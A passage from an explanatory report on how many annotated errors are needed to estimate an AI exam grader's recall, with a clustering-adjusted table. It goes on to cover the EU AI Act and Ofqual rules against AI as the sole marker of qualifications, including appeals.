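Recall is a proportion, so the usual formula for sample size applies. To estimate a recall of about $R$ to within $d$ at 95% confidence, a checker needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, R(1-R)}{d^2}$$

annotated errors. For a recall of 0.8 and a margin of 0.05, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 errors.

The formula assumes that each error is a separate test of the grader. In practice errors cluster within scripts. A grader that misreads one student's unusual method may miss everything that follows from it. If each script contains $m$ errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's success on two errors in the same script, the checker has to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five errors per script:

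| Correlation within scripts | Errors needed | Scripts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 246 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 345 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 443 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 738 | 148 |

An exam board could manage this, but it is a lot of work for one teacher. With 30 scripts, five errors in each and a correlation of 0.2, a teacher could estimate recall to within about 9 percentage points. That is still precise enough to distinguish a grader that finds 80% of the errors from one that finds half.

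A grader can have high overall recall and still miss many errors of one type. If one error in seven is a misconception, a sample of 246 errors contains about 35 misconceptions, and the margin of error on recall for misconceptions alone widens to about 13 points, even without clustering. A checker who cares mostly about misconceptions should look for scripts likely to contain them, or insert some into scripts deliberately.

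For errors that could hurt somebody, such as the missing "do not" in the leaflet, a perfect result on a small sample is less comforting than it sounds. If the grader finds 30 out of 30, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. (With no misses in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about $3/n$.)

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results steer a student's further learning, so it covers feedback during a course as well as final exams. Its requirements for high-risk systems include accuracy, documentation and human oversight, and the overseers must be able to guard against relying too much on the output. These requirements were to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment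 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Ofqual (2024), England's exams regulator, told awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work for formal qualifications breaks its regulations, which require human judgement in marking decisions. It also considers that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks are decided could make results unfair, in a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year. AI may complement human marking or help to check its quality.

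Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026 with more emphasis on innovation and growth. The prohibition appears to stand, since Ofqual said its approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children. It does not cover university degrees or a teacher's use of a grader for homework.

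Ofqual doesn't prohibit all marking by computer. It doesn't count a program as AI if human experts have set its marking matrix and the program can't depart from it. A program that adds up fixed deductions would probably not count as AI, but a language model that supplies the list of errors would.

It is less clear how much the human marker has to do. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who uses particular criteria to judge what level a learner has reached. Someone who approves a column of totals without opening the scripts would hardly fit that definition. Ofqual's working paper *Principles of AI use in marking* considers several ways of combining AI with human markers and stresses validity, transparency, fairness and accountability.

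Appeals may be the hardest part of grading to handle with a score alone. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. He said appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. A candidate who asks why an answer lost four marks needs to know which errors lost them. An examiner who had approved only the total would have to mark the answer again to find out.
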